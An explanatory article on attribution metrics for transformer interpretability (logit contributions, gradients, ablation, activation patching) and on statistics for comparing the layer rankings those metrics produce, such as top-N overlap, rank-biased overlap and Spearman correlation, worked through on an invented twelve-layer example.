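# Cross-checking interpretability metrics by comparing their layer rankings

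## Attribution metrics and the layer rankings they produce

Interpretability research studies how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Much of that work starts with localisation, in which researchers pick a behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and look for the parts of the network that matter for it. Each part they score is called a component, whether it is a whole layer or a single neuron. An attribution metric gives each component a number for how much it matters to a chosen output, and sorting the components by that number gives a ranking. There are many such metrics and their rankings often differ, so it is useful to know how to check whether two metrics rank the same components highly.

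### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block has several heads that run in parallel and move information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP block processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons.

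Each block adds its output to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Layer 11 can therefore still use what layer 3 added, unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

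After the last layer one more matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream at the final token into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. This step is linear, so Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the logits as a sum with one term per component:

logits = (token vector × U) + Σ (head output × U) + Σ (MLP output × U)

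Here U is the unembedding. (A normalisation step rescales the stream just before U, which complicates the sum a little.)

Researchers must also choose which output each metric explains. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end in "Mary". Researchers usually take the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", because a component that affects both logits equally then contributes nothing. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, intervened on the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL as it recalled facts. The last token of the subject looked more important when they measured probability than when they measured logit difference. Two metrics that explain different outputs can give different results for that reason alone.

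### Observational metrics

An observational metric is computed without changing the network's activations or weights. The simplest one is a component's direct contribution to the sum above, which is the dot product of the component's output vector from one forward pass (one run from input to output) and the token's column of U. If this gives 2.1 for "Mary" and 0.6 for "John" for a particular head, that head contributes 1.5 to the logit difference. The contribution can be positive or negative and is measured in logits. A layer's contribution is the sum of the contributions from its heads and its MLP block.

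The sum is exact, but it covers only what a component adds directly to the final stream. An early layer whose output matters only because later layers build on it can have a direct contribution near zero. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for models that score answers, stresses that a component's contribution differs from the effect of removing it. Later layers respond nonlinearly to their inputs, and redundant components can make up for a missing one.

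Gradient-based scores take later layers into account. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes slightly. One backward pass, from output to input, gives this rate for every component. The score is either the size of the gradient or the gradient multiplied by the activation.

Trouble starts where the output is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network whose output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at 2 is zero, so a gradient score gives x no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a neutral baseline x′ and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

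score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. In general, the scores of all input features add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline. The method originally scored input features, and later researchers applied the same calculation to activations inside the network. It requires calculating the gradient at many points along the line, and its scores depend on the baseline.

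Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards, but it passes on shares of the output. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) start with the output score as the total "relevance" and divide each neuron's relevance among its inputs. The simplest rule divides it in proportion to what each input contributed. If a neuron has relevance 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its activation, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Many rules satisfy that condition, as Bach and colleagues note, so two scores with this name can differ.

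The last observational family measures how much a layer changes its input representation. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, describe the usual version, which is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output vectors, averaged over tokens and texts. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, so a layer that doubled every vector's length would score zero. The calculation doesn't use the model's answer, so this score fits the definition of an attribution metric most loosely. Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that the score can mislead badly. For any small number, they can construct a transformer with perfect accuracy whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score, but whose accuracy falls to zero when that layer is removed. The construction works because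 later layers amplify a tiny change.

### Interventional metrics

An interventional metric changes a component and measures what happens to the output. Ablation is the bluntest form: the researcher removes a component's contribution and runs the network again. In a transformer this is easy to do to a whole layer, since a layer that adds nothing to the residual stream simply lets the stream pass. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, score each layer by the loss (the model's error on a task) without the layer minus the loss with it. Hinostroza and colleagues use accuracy and correct for guessing:

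score = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

Accuracy below chance counts as chance. On questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%, a layer whose removal lowers accuracy from 85% to 55% scores 1 − (55 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 0.5. A negative score means that the model does better without the layer.

Removing a contribution can mean setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. Either replacement may put the network in a state that no real input produces, and later layers may then behave oddly for reasons largely unrelated to the behaviour under study.

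Activation patching avoids some of this by using an activation from a real input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the output of one MLP block with the saved output. The score is the resulting shift in the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". Repeating the second run for each block gives each one a score. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the scores identify components that handle the landmark. A component that the model uses in the same way on both prompts, such as one that handles English grammar, will score near zero however much the model depends on it.

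Patching can be done in two directions. Researchers can put an activation from the altered prompt into the original run to test whether the component is necessary for the output, or put an original activation into the altered run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the output. The resulting rankings may differ because, if an output requires two components together, corrupting either one disrupts it, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

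The cost of patching is one forward pass per component per pair of prompts. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a fast approximation, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) · gradient on this prompt

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Nothing in the network changes during the calculation, so attribution patching is an observational metric, even though the quantity it estimates is interventional. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He reports that the approximation is decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for large pieces, such as the entire residual stream.

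Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways in which the estimate can miss important components. The gradient may be taken at a flat spot, as in the one-variable network above. A component's direct effect and its effect through later layers may also nearly cancel, so that a small error in either can bring the estimate close to zero. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the formula but replaced the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. They judged their method by how closely its scores followed those of activation patching, which they treated as the ground truth.

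### Why researchers compare metrics

Nobody has a list of the components that matter in an ordinary trained network. For one model in their benchmark *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) got around this by training the model to contain a circuit (a set of connected components that carries out a task) that they had specified in advance. For the other models, they judged a metric indirectly, by how well its highest-scoring components reproduce the model's behaviour when the rest carry activations from a different input. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same difficulty years earlier. When an attribution looked wrong, they could think of no empirical test to tell whether the cause was a bad metric, a badly behaved model or an artefact of disturbing the input.

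The other reason is compute. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and exact patching would take a forward pass for each. There are far fewer layers, but measuring the accuracy drop for each layer on ten datasets still requires running all ten datasets once per layer. Researchers therefore substitute metrics that take less compute, and it makes sense to check the substitute on a case small enough to run both. Syed and colleagues (2023) did this in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and found only a fairly weak fit between attribution patching and activation patching.

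Even the compute-heavy metrics are incomplete. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out that components interact, so a full causal account of n components would need an intervention on every subset of them. This would take 2ⁿ forward passes, which is 4,096 for twelve layers and infeasible for eighty. Their method learns an ordering of components by training, and it ranked first on the MIB leaderboard, scoring 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95. They still describe the existing choices (interventions, gradients and learned masks) as trade-offs with no clear winner for every use.

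Two metrics can disagree without either being wrong. Abbes and colleagues compared the loss from removing a layer with how much the layer's weights change in later training, and concluded that such metrics measure different properties of the model rather than a single underlying ranking. Agreement is stronger evidence when the metrics have different weaknesses, because two gradient-based scores can both miss a component where the gradient is near zero.

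### From scores to ranks

Direct contribution is measured in logits, ablation is measured in loss or percentage points, and change in representation is a unitless number between 0 and 2. Ranking the components by score, with rank 1 for the highest, puts all three metrics on one scale. (Some researchers count the other way. Hinostroza and colleagues give rank 1 to the least relevant layer, and mixing the two conventions makes a perfect match look like a perfect reversal.) *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) subtracts each component's rank on one metric from its rank on another and flags components whose ranks differ by six places or more. Ranks discard the distances between scores, however, so 0.90, 0.89 and 0.10 become 1, 2 and 3, as if the gaps were equal.

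Before sorting, the researcher has to decide how to treat negative scores, which arise because some heads consistently push the model away from the right answer. Suppose three layers contribute +2.0, −1.5 and +0.3 to the logit difference. The second layer ranks last by signed score but second by absolute value. The right choice depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues use separate measures for finding components that help the model do the task and for finding components with any strong effect. Edin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, therefore switched to absolute scores for the second measure. In a cross-check, both metrics need the same treatment, or layers that work strongly against the right answer will rank near the bottom of one list and near the top of the other.

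Averaging over prompts can also hide a layer's effect. If the effect is +3 on one prompt and −3 on another, averaging first and then taking the absolute value gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 3. Kramár and colleagues average first when they define the true effect, but take absolute values first when they compute attribution patching, to lower the risk that opposite effects hide an important component. A single prompt can also dominate an average. A layer with scores of 10, 0 and 0 on three prompts averages 3.3 and outranks a layer that scores 3 on every prompt, although the second layer scores higher on two of the three. Selecting components separately for each prompt is one way to avoid this. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, took the top-scoring 10% of components on each prompt, then kept those that appeared in at least half of these selections.

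Layers rarely tie on continuous scores but often tie on accuracy. On 200 test questions, accuracy moves in steps of half a percentage point, so several layers may well share a score. The accuracy formula above also creates ties, because every layer whose removal leaves the model at or below chance scores exactly 1. Statisticians usually give tied items the average of the places they occupy, so two layers that share fourth and fifth place both get 4.5. These averaged ranks work for a correlation but don't determine which of the two layers belongs in a top four, so the researcher should choose a rule for that before looking at the other ranking.

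Finally, the two rankings must cover the same components. A layer's direct contribution is the sum of the direct contributions of its heads and MLP block, but the effect of ablating the layer is generally not the sum of the effects of ablating them one at a time, because they interact. Scores for whole layers should therefore come from interventions on whole layers.

### Two rankings of twelve layers

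Take an invented transformer with twelve layers, numbered from 1 at the input to 12 at the output, and two metrics that have each scored every layer without ties. From most to least important, metric A orders the layers 8, 9, 7, 10, 6, 11, 5, 12, 4, 3, 2, 1. Metric B orders them 10, 7, 9, 11, 8, 6, 12, 5, 3, 4, 1, 2. A might be direct contribution and B ablation, though the arithmetic is the same for any pair. Listing the ranks by layer makes the comparison easier:

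| Layer | Rank under A | Rank under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 11 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 7 |

Most layers' ranks differ by one place between A and B. The exceptions are layer 8, which ranks first under A and fifth under B; layer 10, which ranks fourth under A and first under B; and layer 11, which ranks two places higher under B.

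To cross-check these lists, researchers first count the layers that appear in the top N of both, called the top-N overlap. They then compute the Spearman correlation (ρ), which compares the two sets of ranks over all the layers and runs from −1 for a reversed order to +1 for an identical one. If the lists agree well enough to combine, researchers merge them into a consensus ranking and use it to decide which layers to examine first. Finally, they ablate or patch the layers at the top of the consensus and measure whether the network's behaviour changes more than it does after the same intervention on other layers.

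## Top-N overlap: whether two metrics select the same layers

Researchers usually examine only the few highest-ranked layers, so top-N overlap is the most direct way to compare two metrics. With N = 5, metric A selects layers 8, 9, 7, 10 and 6, and metric B selects layers 10, 7, 9, 11 and 8. Both select layers 7, 8, 9 and 10, but only A selects layer 6 and only B selects layer 11.

If x is the number of shared layers, researchers report the result as a count, as a share of N or as a Jaccard index:

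count = x = 4

share of N = x / N = 4/5 = 0.80

Jaccard index = x / (2N − x) = 4/6 = 0.67

The Jaccard index divides the number of layers in both selections by the number in at least one of them (six here). It is lower than the share of N unless the selections are identical or have no layers in common. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024), a study of explanations for text classifiers, points out that a Jaccard index of 0.50 corresponds to replacing a third of the words, not half. Overlap figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same formula.

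### The overlap to expect by chance

Two unrelated metrics will still share some top layers by chance. If B's ranking of the 12 layers were random, each layer in A's top five would have a 5 in 12 chance of being in B's top five, so the expected overlap would be 5 × 5/12 ≈ 2.08 layers. For the top N of L components, the expected overlap is N²/L, which is N/L as a share of N.

The probability of a particular overlap comes from counting selections. There are 792 ways to choose five layers from twelve. One of them matches A's selection exactly. Another 35 match four of A's layers, because there are five ways to choose which four to keep and seven ways to fill the remaining place. The probability of sharing four or more is therefore 36/792 = 0.045. In general,

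P(overlap = x) = C(N, x) × C(L − N, N − x) / C(L, N)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution, and adding up the probabilities for x and above gives Fisher's one-tailed exact test. Biologists use it on ranked lists of genes. *Identification of TIMP1-induced dysregulation of epithelial-mesenchymal transition*, for example, applies it to test whether gene lists from two bowel diseases and an intestinal tumour overlap more than chance would produce.

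An overlap of 4/5 is nearly double the chance level, but about 1 in 22 random orderings would do at least as well. An overlap of 3/5 would be weak evidence, since 31% of random orderings reach it. This baseline treats every ordering as equally likely, so it is too low if both metrics favour late layers for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

The same share means something very different when there are many components. With N = 5 and twelve layers, a share of 0.42 is what chance gives. With N = 1,000 and a million neurons, chance gives a share of 0.001, or one neuron, so a share of 0.42 would be 420 times the chance level. The probability has the opposite problem at that scale. If two metrics shared only ten of their top thousand neurons, the chance of a random ordering doing as well would be about one in nine million, even though the metrics disagreed about 99% of their selections. It therefore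 makes sense to report the size of the overlap alongside its probability. One way to put the size on a common scale is to subtract the chance level:

corrected share = (x/N − N/L) / (1 − N/L)

This equals 0 when the overlap is at the chance level and 1 when the selections are identical. It equals Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. In the example, it is (0.80 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.66.

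### Choosing N

Nothing in the example makes five the natural cut-off, and other choices give quite different results:

| N | Shared layers | Share of N | Share expected by chance | Probability of at least this overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
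| 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.045 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.002 |

Looking only at N = 2 would suggest that the metrics disagree completely, while looking only at N = 6 would suggest complete agreement. It is safest to fix N before computing the second ranking, ideally at the number of layers the researcher has time to examine. A researcher who tries several values and reports the best one can't rely on the probability in the last column, because each extra try is another chance of a lucky match.

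The alternative is to show the whole curve. Its right-hand end should be interpreted carefully, because the share always reaches 1 when N = L. Once N passes half of L, the two selections must share at least 2N − L layers. For example, two sets of eight layers out of twelve have at least four in common, however much the metrics disagree.

*Constitutive activation of oncogenic PDGFRα-mutant proteins occurring in GIST patients* criticises most methods for comparing gene lists for requiring an arbitrary threshold, and uses rank-rank hypergeometric overlap instead. This method calculates the hypergeometric probability for many pairs of cut-offs, which can differ between the two lists, and plots the results as a heat map. With twelve layers, the table above is probably enough, but a heat map could be useful for thousands of attention heads or neurons.

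### Giving more weight to the top places

Top-N overlap ignores order, so two top-ten lists that are exact reverses of each other count as a perfect match. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar raised this problem in *Comparing Top k Lists* (2003) when they were looking for ways to compare search engines. In the example, A and B put the four shared layers in opposite orders, which the overlap also ignores.

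Their remedy is to calculate the share at every depth from 1 to N and average the results. If x_d is the number of shared layers in the top d places,

average overlap = (1/N) × Σ x_d / d, for d = 1 to N

Fagin and colleagues define the intersection metric, a distance, as one minus this average. In the example, the average to depth 5 is (0 + 0 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5) / 5 = 0.44. The expected average for random orderings is (N + 1)/(2L) = 0.25.

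The score is so much lower than 0.80 because a layer counts only from the depth at which both lists include it. Layers 7 and 9 enter at depth 3 and add 0.16 each. Layer 10 enters at depth 4 and adds 0.09. Layer 8, which A ranks first, enters only at depth 5 and adds 0.04. A layer that both metrics ranked first would have added 0.46, which is more than the example's entire score.

Fagin and colleagues also proved that many order-based distances, including several that count pairs of items ranked in opposite orders, stay within a constant factor of one another. The intersection metric does not stay within a constant factor of them, even after rescaling. So choosing between an overlap measure and an order measure matters more than choosing among those order measures.

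Average overlap still depends on where the researcher stops. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO), which has no fixed stopping point. The weights shrink steadily with depth instead:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × x_d / d, for d = 1, 2, 3, …

The parameter p, called persistence, lies between 0 and 1. It is the probability that an imagined reader going down the two lists together continues from each place to the next. The weight at depth d is the probability that the reader stops there. The average stopping depth is 1/(1 − p), which is two places for p = 0.5 and ten for p = 0.9, so a lower p concentrates the score on the first few places.

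Applying this to twelve layers requires a rule for depths beyond 12. The two lists contain the same layers by then, so it is reasonable to keep the share at 1 from there on. The results are:

| Persistence p | RBO of A and B | Average for random orderings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

At p = 0.5 the example scores barely above chance, because depth 1 gets half the weight and depth 2 a quarter, and the two rankings share no layers at either depth. At p = 0.9 the score looks high, but random orderings also average 0.60, because two short lists of the same layers must overlap completely by the end. An RBO score for layers is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with p and the average for random orderings.

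Webber and colleagues designed the measure for lists such as search results, where two lists may share few items and the researcher sees only the top of each. They calculate lower and upper bounds on the score from the visible items, and the bounds get closer as more of the lists becomes available. The measure suits rankings of neurons better than rankings of layers, because a researcher may well keep only the top few thousand of a million neurons.

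*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) argues for using RBO to compare the words that an explanation method ranks as most important to a text classifier. In a simulation with 50,000 orderings of 50 features, RBO changed smoothly, whereas the other measures changed in steps and gave zero similarity for more than half the orderings.

Ties can inflate all of these scores. If several layers tie under both metrics and the software sorts them by layer number, they appear in the same order in both lists, which looks like agreement. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found this effect in search results, where 77% of the systems they examined produced ties. One of their solutions is to average over every way of breaking the ties, which can be done by counting each tied item as a fraction. If two layers share fifth and sixth place, each counts as half a member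 of the top five.

### Agreement measures from explainable machine learning

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first asked what practitioners mean by disagreement. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods that score input features, such as a loan applicant's salary or a word in a sentence. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The set of top features was the most critical information for 21 of them, who typically looked at the top five to ten. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable.

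From these answers Krishna and colleagues derived six measures. One is Spearman correlation over a chosen set of features. The other five are shares, and they work equally well for layers:

| Measure | What it counts | A and B, top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top-k items that appear in both lists | 0.80 |
| Rank agreement | Top-k items in the same place in both lists | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top-k items whose scores have the same sign | At most 0.80 |
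| Signed rank agreement | Top-k items with the same place and sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of items in the same order in both lists | 0.83 (all 12 layers) |

Feature agreement is another name for top-N overlap. Sign agreement is a useful addition when the rankings use absolute scores, because two metrics can select the same layer even if one scores it as helping the right answer and the other as hurting it.

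Rank agreement is harder to recommend for layers. It is zero in the example because no layer has the same rank under A and B, though most ranks differ by only one place. Pairwise rank agreement is less strict, and 55 of the 66 pairs of layers are in the same order under both metrics.

Krishna and colleagues applied the six measures to six explanation methods and four datasets of tables, text and images. Their results on one dataset, about criminal defendants, show how much the chance level matters. The dataset had seven features, and they compared the top five. Feature agreement was among the higher of the six measures, but any two selections of five features from seven share at least three. Feature agreement therefore could not have fallen below 0.60, and random orderings would average 0.71.

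On news articles, the comparison used the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, so feature agreement by chance would be roughly 0.25. The plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input had a feature agreement of 0.61, well above chance. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

The image results varied most. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both alter the input, had a feature agreement of 0.95 when they scored regions of an image. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that scoring regions rather than pixels may explain the difference. But the two comparisons used different methods and different measures, so the cause is unclear.

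They then asked participants in an online study how they handled disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 who said they had encountered any, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, and five described no way of resolving them. The other two proposed measuring something else, such as how faithfully each explanation matched the model.

Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, later raised the agreement between methods by splitting news articles into segments and explaining each segment separately. But shorter lists also raise the overlap expected by chance if k stays the same, so such a gain needs to be checked against N/L.

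Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the model instead, adding a term to the training objective that rewarded agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients. On a housing dataset, pairwise rank agreement between those two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training objective did not include, rose from 56% to 79%. The models lost some accuracy, and Schwarzschild and colleagues note that more agreement does not in itself make a model more interpretable. Their result also means that an overlap score between two metrics measured on one model may not carry over to another.

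### Whether the choice of measure changes the result

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, calculated Spearman correlation, RBO and Kendall's tau on the same rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 0.67 for A and B. The authors ranked training documents by how much each contributed to a language model's output. They compared 12 scoring methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings (vectors from a separate model that represent meaning) and shared words. They tested the methods on five tasks and seven models, with 1,000 documents for each combination.

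All three measures showed weak agreement between families. Within families, only the two embedding methods agreed strongly on all three.

Schoenegger and Roth also used each measure to arrange the methods in a tree, with the methods that agreed most on neighbouring branches, and then correlated the trees. RBO trees correlated at 0.57 with both Spearman and Kendall trees, and Spearman and Kendall trees correlated with each other at 0.61. Spearman trees from different models and tasks also correlated with one another at only 0.61, so switching to a measure that favours the top places made little extra difference to which methods grouped together. However, these rankings had 1,000 items, and a change in the first two places can matter much more when there are only twelve layers.

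Schoenegger and Roth also conclude that methods can agree on pairs of documents while disagreeing on the full ranking, which seems doubtful. For each test example, they fitted a regression that used the difference between two documents' scores under one method to predict which document another method would rank higher. For some pairs of methods, prediction accuracy was high even though rank correlation was negligible.

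However, a regression with one input and no intercept can do little more than keep or reverse the first method's order, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.5 or −0.5. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero suggests that the two methods ordered documents similarly on some test examples and oppositely on others. The same cancellation can occur when researchers average agreement between layer rankings over many prompts, so they should report the spread as well as the mean.

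## Spearman correlation over all layers and over the shared layers

Top-N overlap depends on a cut-off and ignores the order of the layers within the top N. Spearman correlation (ρ) needs no cut-off and uses every layer's rank. But ρ depends heavily on which layers the researcher includes, and for metrics A and B it can be 0.87, 0.09 or −1.

### The formula

If d is the difference between a layer's two ranks and n is the number of layers,

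ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The average value of Σd² over all possible orderings is n(n² − 1)/6, so ρ is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1, random ones average 0, and reversed rankings give −1 because their disagreement is twice the chance value.

In the example, nine layers differ by one place between the two rankings and together add 9 to the total of squared differences. Layer 8 differs by four places and adds 16, layer 10 adds 9 and layer 11 adds 4. The total is 38, compared with an average of 286 for random rankings, so ρ = 1 − 38/286 = 0.87.

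This formula is a shortcut that works only without ties. The general definition is the Pearson correlation of the two sets of ranks, where Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely paired values follow a straight line:

ρ = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²)

Here a and b are a layer's ranks under the two metrics (averaged where layers tie), and ā and b̄ are the mean ranks. *Where to Adapt Matters* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to compare two layer scores: the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, and the average squared gradient for the layer's weights. Across four language models and two tasks, ρ ranged from −0.76 to −0.91. The sign is negative because a low similarity means the layer changes its input a lot.

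Ties can make the shortcut noticeably wrong. Suppose B is the drop in accuracy when a layer is removed, and removing any one of its eight lowest-ranked layers leaves accuracy unchanged. Those eight layers share rank 8.5. The general formula then gives 0.57, while the shortcut gives 0.63.

### Three correlations from the same two rankings

A researcher can calculate ρ over all the layers, over the layers in either top five, or over the shared set:

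| Layers included | n | Σd² | Chance average of Σd² | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 12 | 38 | 286 | 0.87 |
| In either top five (6 to 11) | 6 | 32 | 35 | 0.09 |
| In both top fives (7 to 10) | 4 | 20 | 10 | −1.00 |

The layers need new ranks within each subset. Layer 8 ranks fifth under B but fourth among the shared layers. Putting the original ranks into the shortcut formula gives −1.7 for the shared set, which is impossible for a correlation.

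Spearman's ρ over all 12 layers measures how similarly the metrics rank the whole network, but much of its value can come from coarse distinctions. If two metrics agreed only on which six layers belong in the top half, and ordered the layers within each half at random, ρ would still average 0.76. A value of 0.87 is therefore compatible with substantial disagreement about the layers a researcher would examine.

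The value for six layers measures how similarly the metrics rank the layers that at least one of them selects. It is hard to interpret because the selection itself lowers ρ. A layer that only A selects ranks high in A's list but necessarily below all five of B's selections in B's list, and the reverse holds for a layer that only B selects. If two unrelated metrics share two of their top five layers, about as many as expected by chance, ρ over the eight layers in either list averages −0.43. If they share none, it averages −0.76. With four shared layers, as here, the average is −0.09, so the observed 0.09 is close to what unrelated orderings would give.

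The value for the shared set measures how well the metrics agree on the order of the layers that both select. A orders the four layers 8, 9, 7, 10, and B orders them in exact reverse. This disagreement matters if the researcher has time to study only one layer, but hardly matters if the plan is to ablate all four.

### Why narrowing to the top usually lowers the correlation

Suppose a third metric, C, gave the same ranking as A but with the first and second layers swapped, the third and fourth swapped, and so on, so that every layer's rank differed by one place. ρ would be 0.96 over all 12 layers, 0.83 over the top six, 0.60 over the top four, and −1 over the top two. It falls because the disagreement per layer stays the same while the spread of ranks it is compared with shrinks.

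Statisticians call this range restriction, and *Locally structured correlation (LSC) plots describe inhomogeneity* traces the classic example to a 1949 study by Thorndike. For example, if a university admits only applicants with high exam scores, the scores of the admitted students vary little and may barely predict their later grades, even if the exam predicted grades well across all applicants. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it orders the people who passed it. Judging a metric by ρ on the shared set is much the same.

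Range restriction can also hide close agreement between two instruments. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* compares a wearable blood-oxygen sensor with a reference device on healthy young adults. After exercise, the reference readings all fell between 96% and 99%, and the correlation was low. Changing one of the twenty sensor readings by a few percentage points changed the correlation noticeably. *A ratiometric-based measure of gene co-expression* quotes the statisticians Bland and Altman, who say that a correlation depends on the population as well as the variables. They warn against inferring from a small correlation in a restricted group that the variables have little or no relation.

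Range restriction doesn't explain the whole drop in ρ, though. The six layers outside both top fives (1 to 5 and 12) also cover half of the ranks, and re-ranking them gives ρ = 0.83. Narrowing to the lower half barely lowers ρ, while narrowing to the upper half lowers it to 0.09, so A and B do agree less about the order of the important layers. Computing ρ on an equally large set of low-ranked layers is an easy way to make this check, although the low-ranked layers in a real network may have near-zero scores whose order is mostly noise.

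### A case from sparse-autoencoder benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports metrics that agreed on how to rank very different items but disagreed on similar ones. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions, ideally ones with a recognisable meaning. Nobody knows a language model's true directions, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect benchmarks. One benchmark measures how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from only a few of the directions. The benchmarks rank whole autoencoders rather than layers, but the statistics are the same.

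Chanin trained two groups of four autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoders in the first group differed in architecture and in how many directions could be active at once. Those in the second group shared an architecture and differed in a single training setting. Chanin ranked the autoencoders in each group by every benchmark score that varied between autoencoders at least as much as it fluctuated during training, then calculated ρ for each pair of scores. The mean ρ was 0.44 for the first group and 0.08 for the second.

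The second group's members were so alike that noise largely decided their order. Chanin trained each of the four versions with three random seeds and measured how much of the variation in each score came from the version. That share clearly exceeded what noise alone would produce for only 7 of 34 scores. Reconstruction error, a basic measure of how well an autoencoder reproduces its input, ranked the four versions in the same order for every seed. But one widely used benchmark score, which measures how well removing directions corrects a biased classifier, had a mean ρ of −0.20 with itself across seeds, so it could hardly agree with another metric on the order.

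The drop from 0.44 to 0.08 probably has other causes too. Chanin trained the first group on five times as much text, and the first mean covers 30 scores while the second covers 17. Many of these scores come from the same benchmark at different settings, so they aren't independent.

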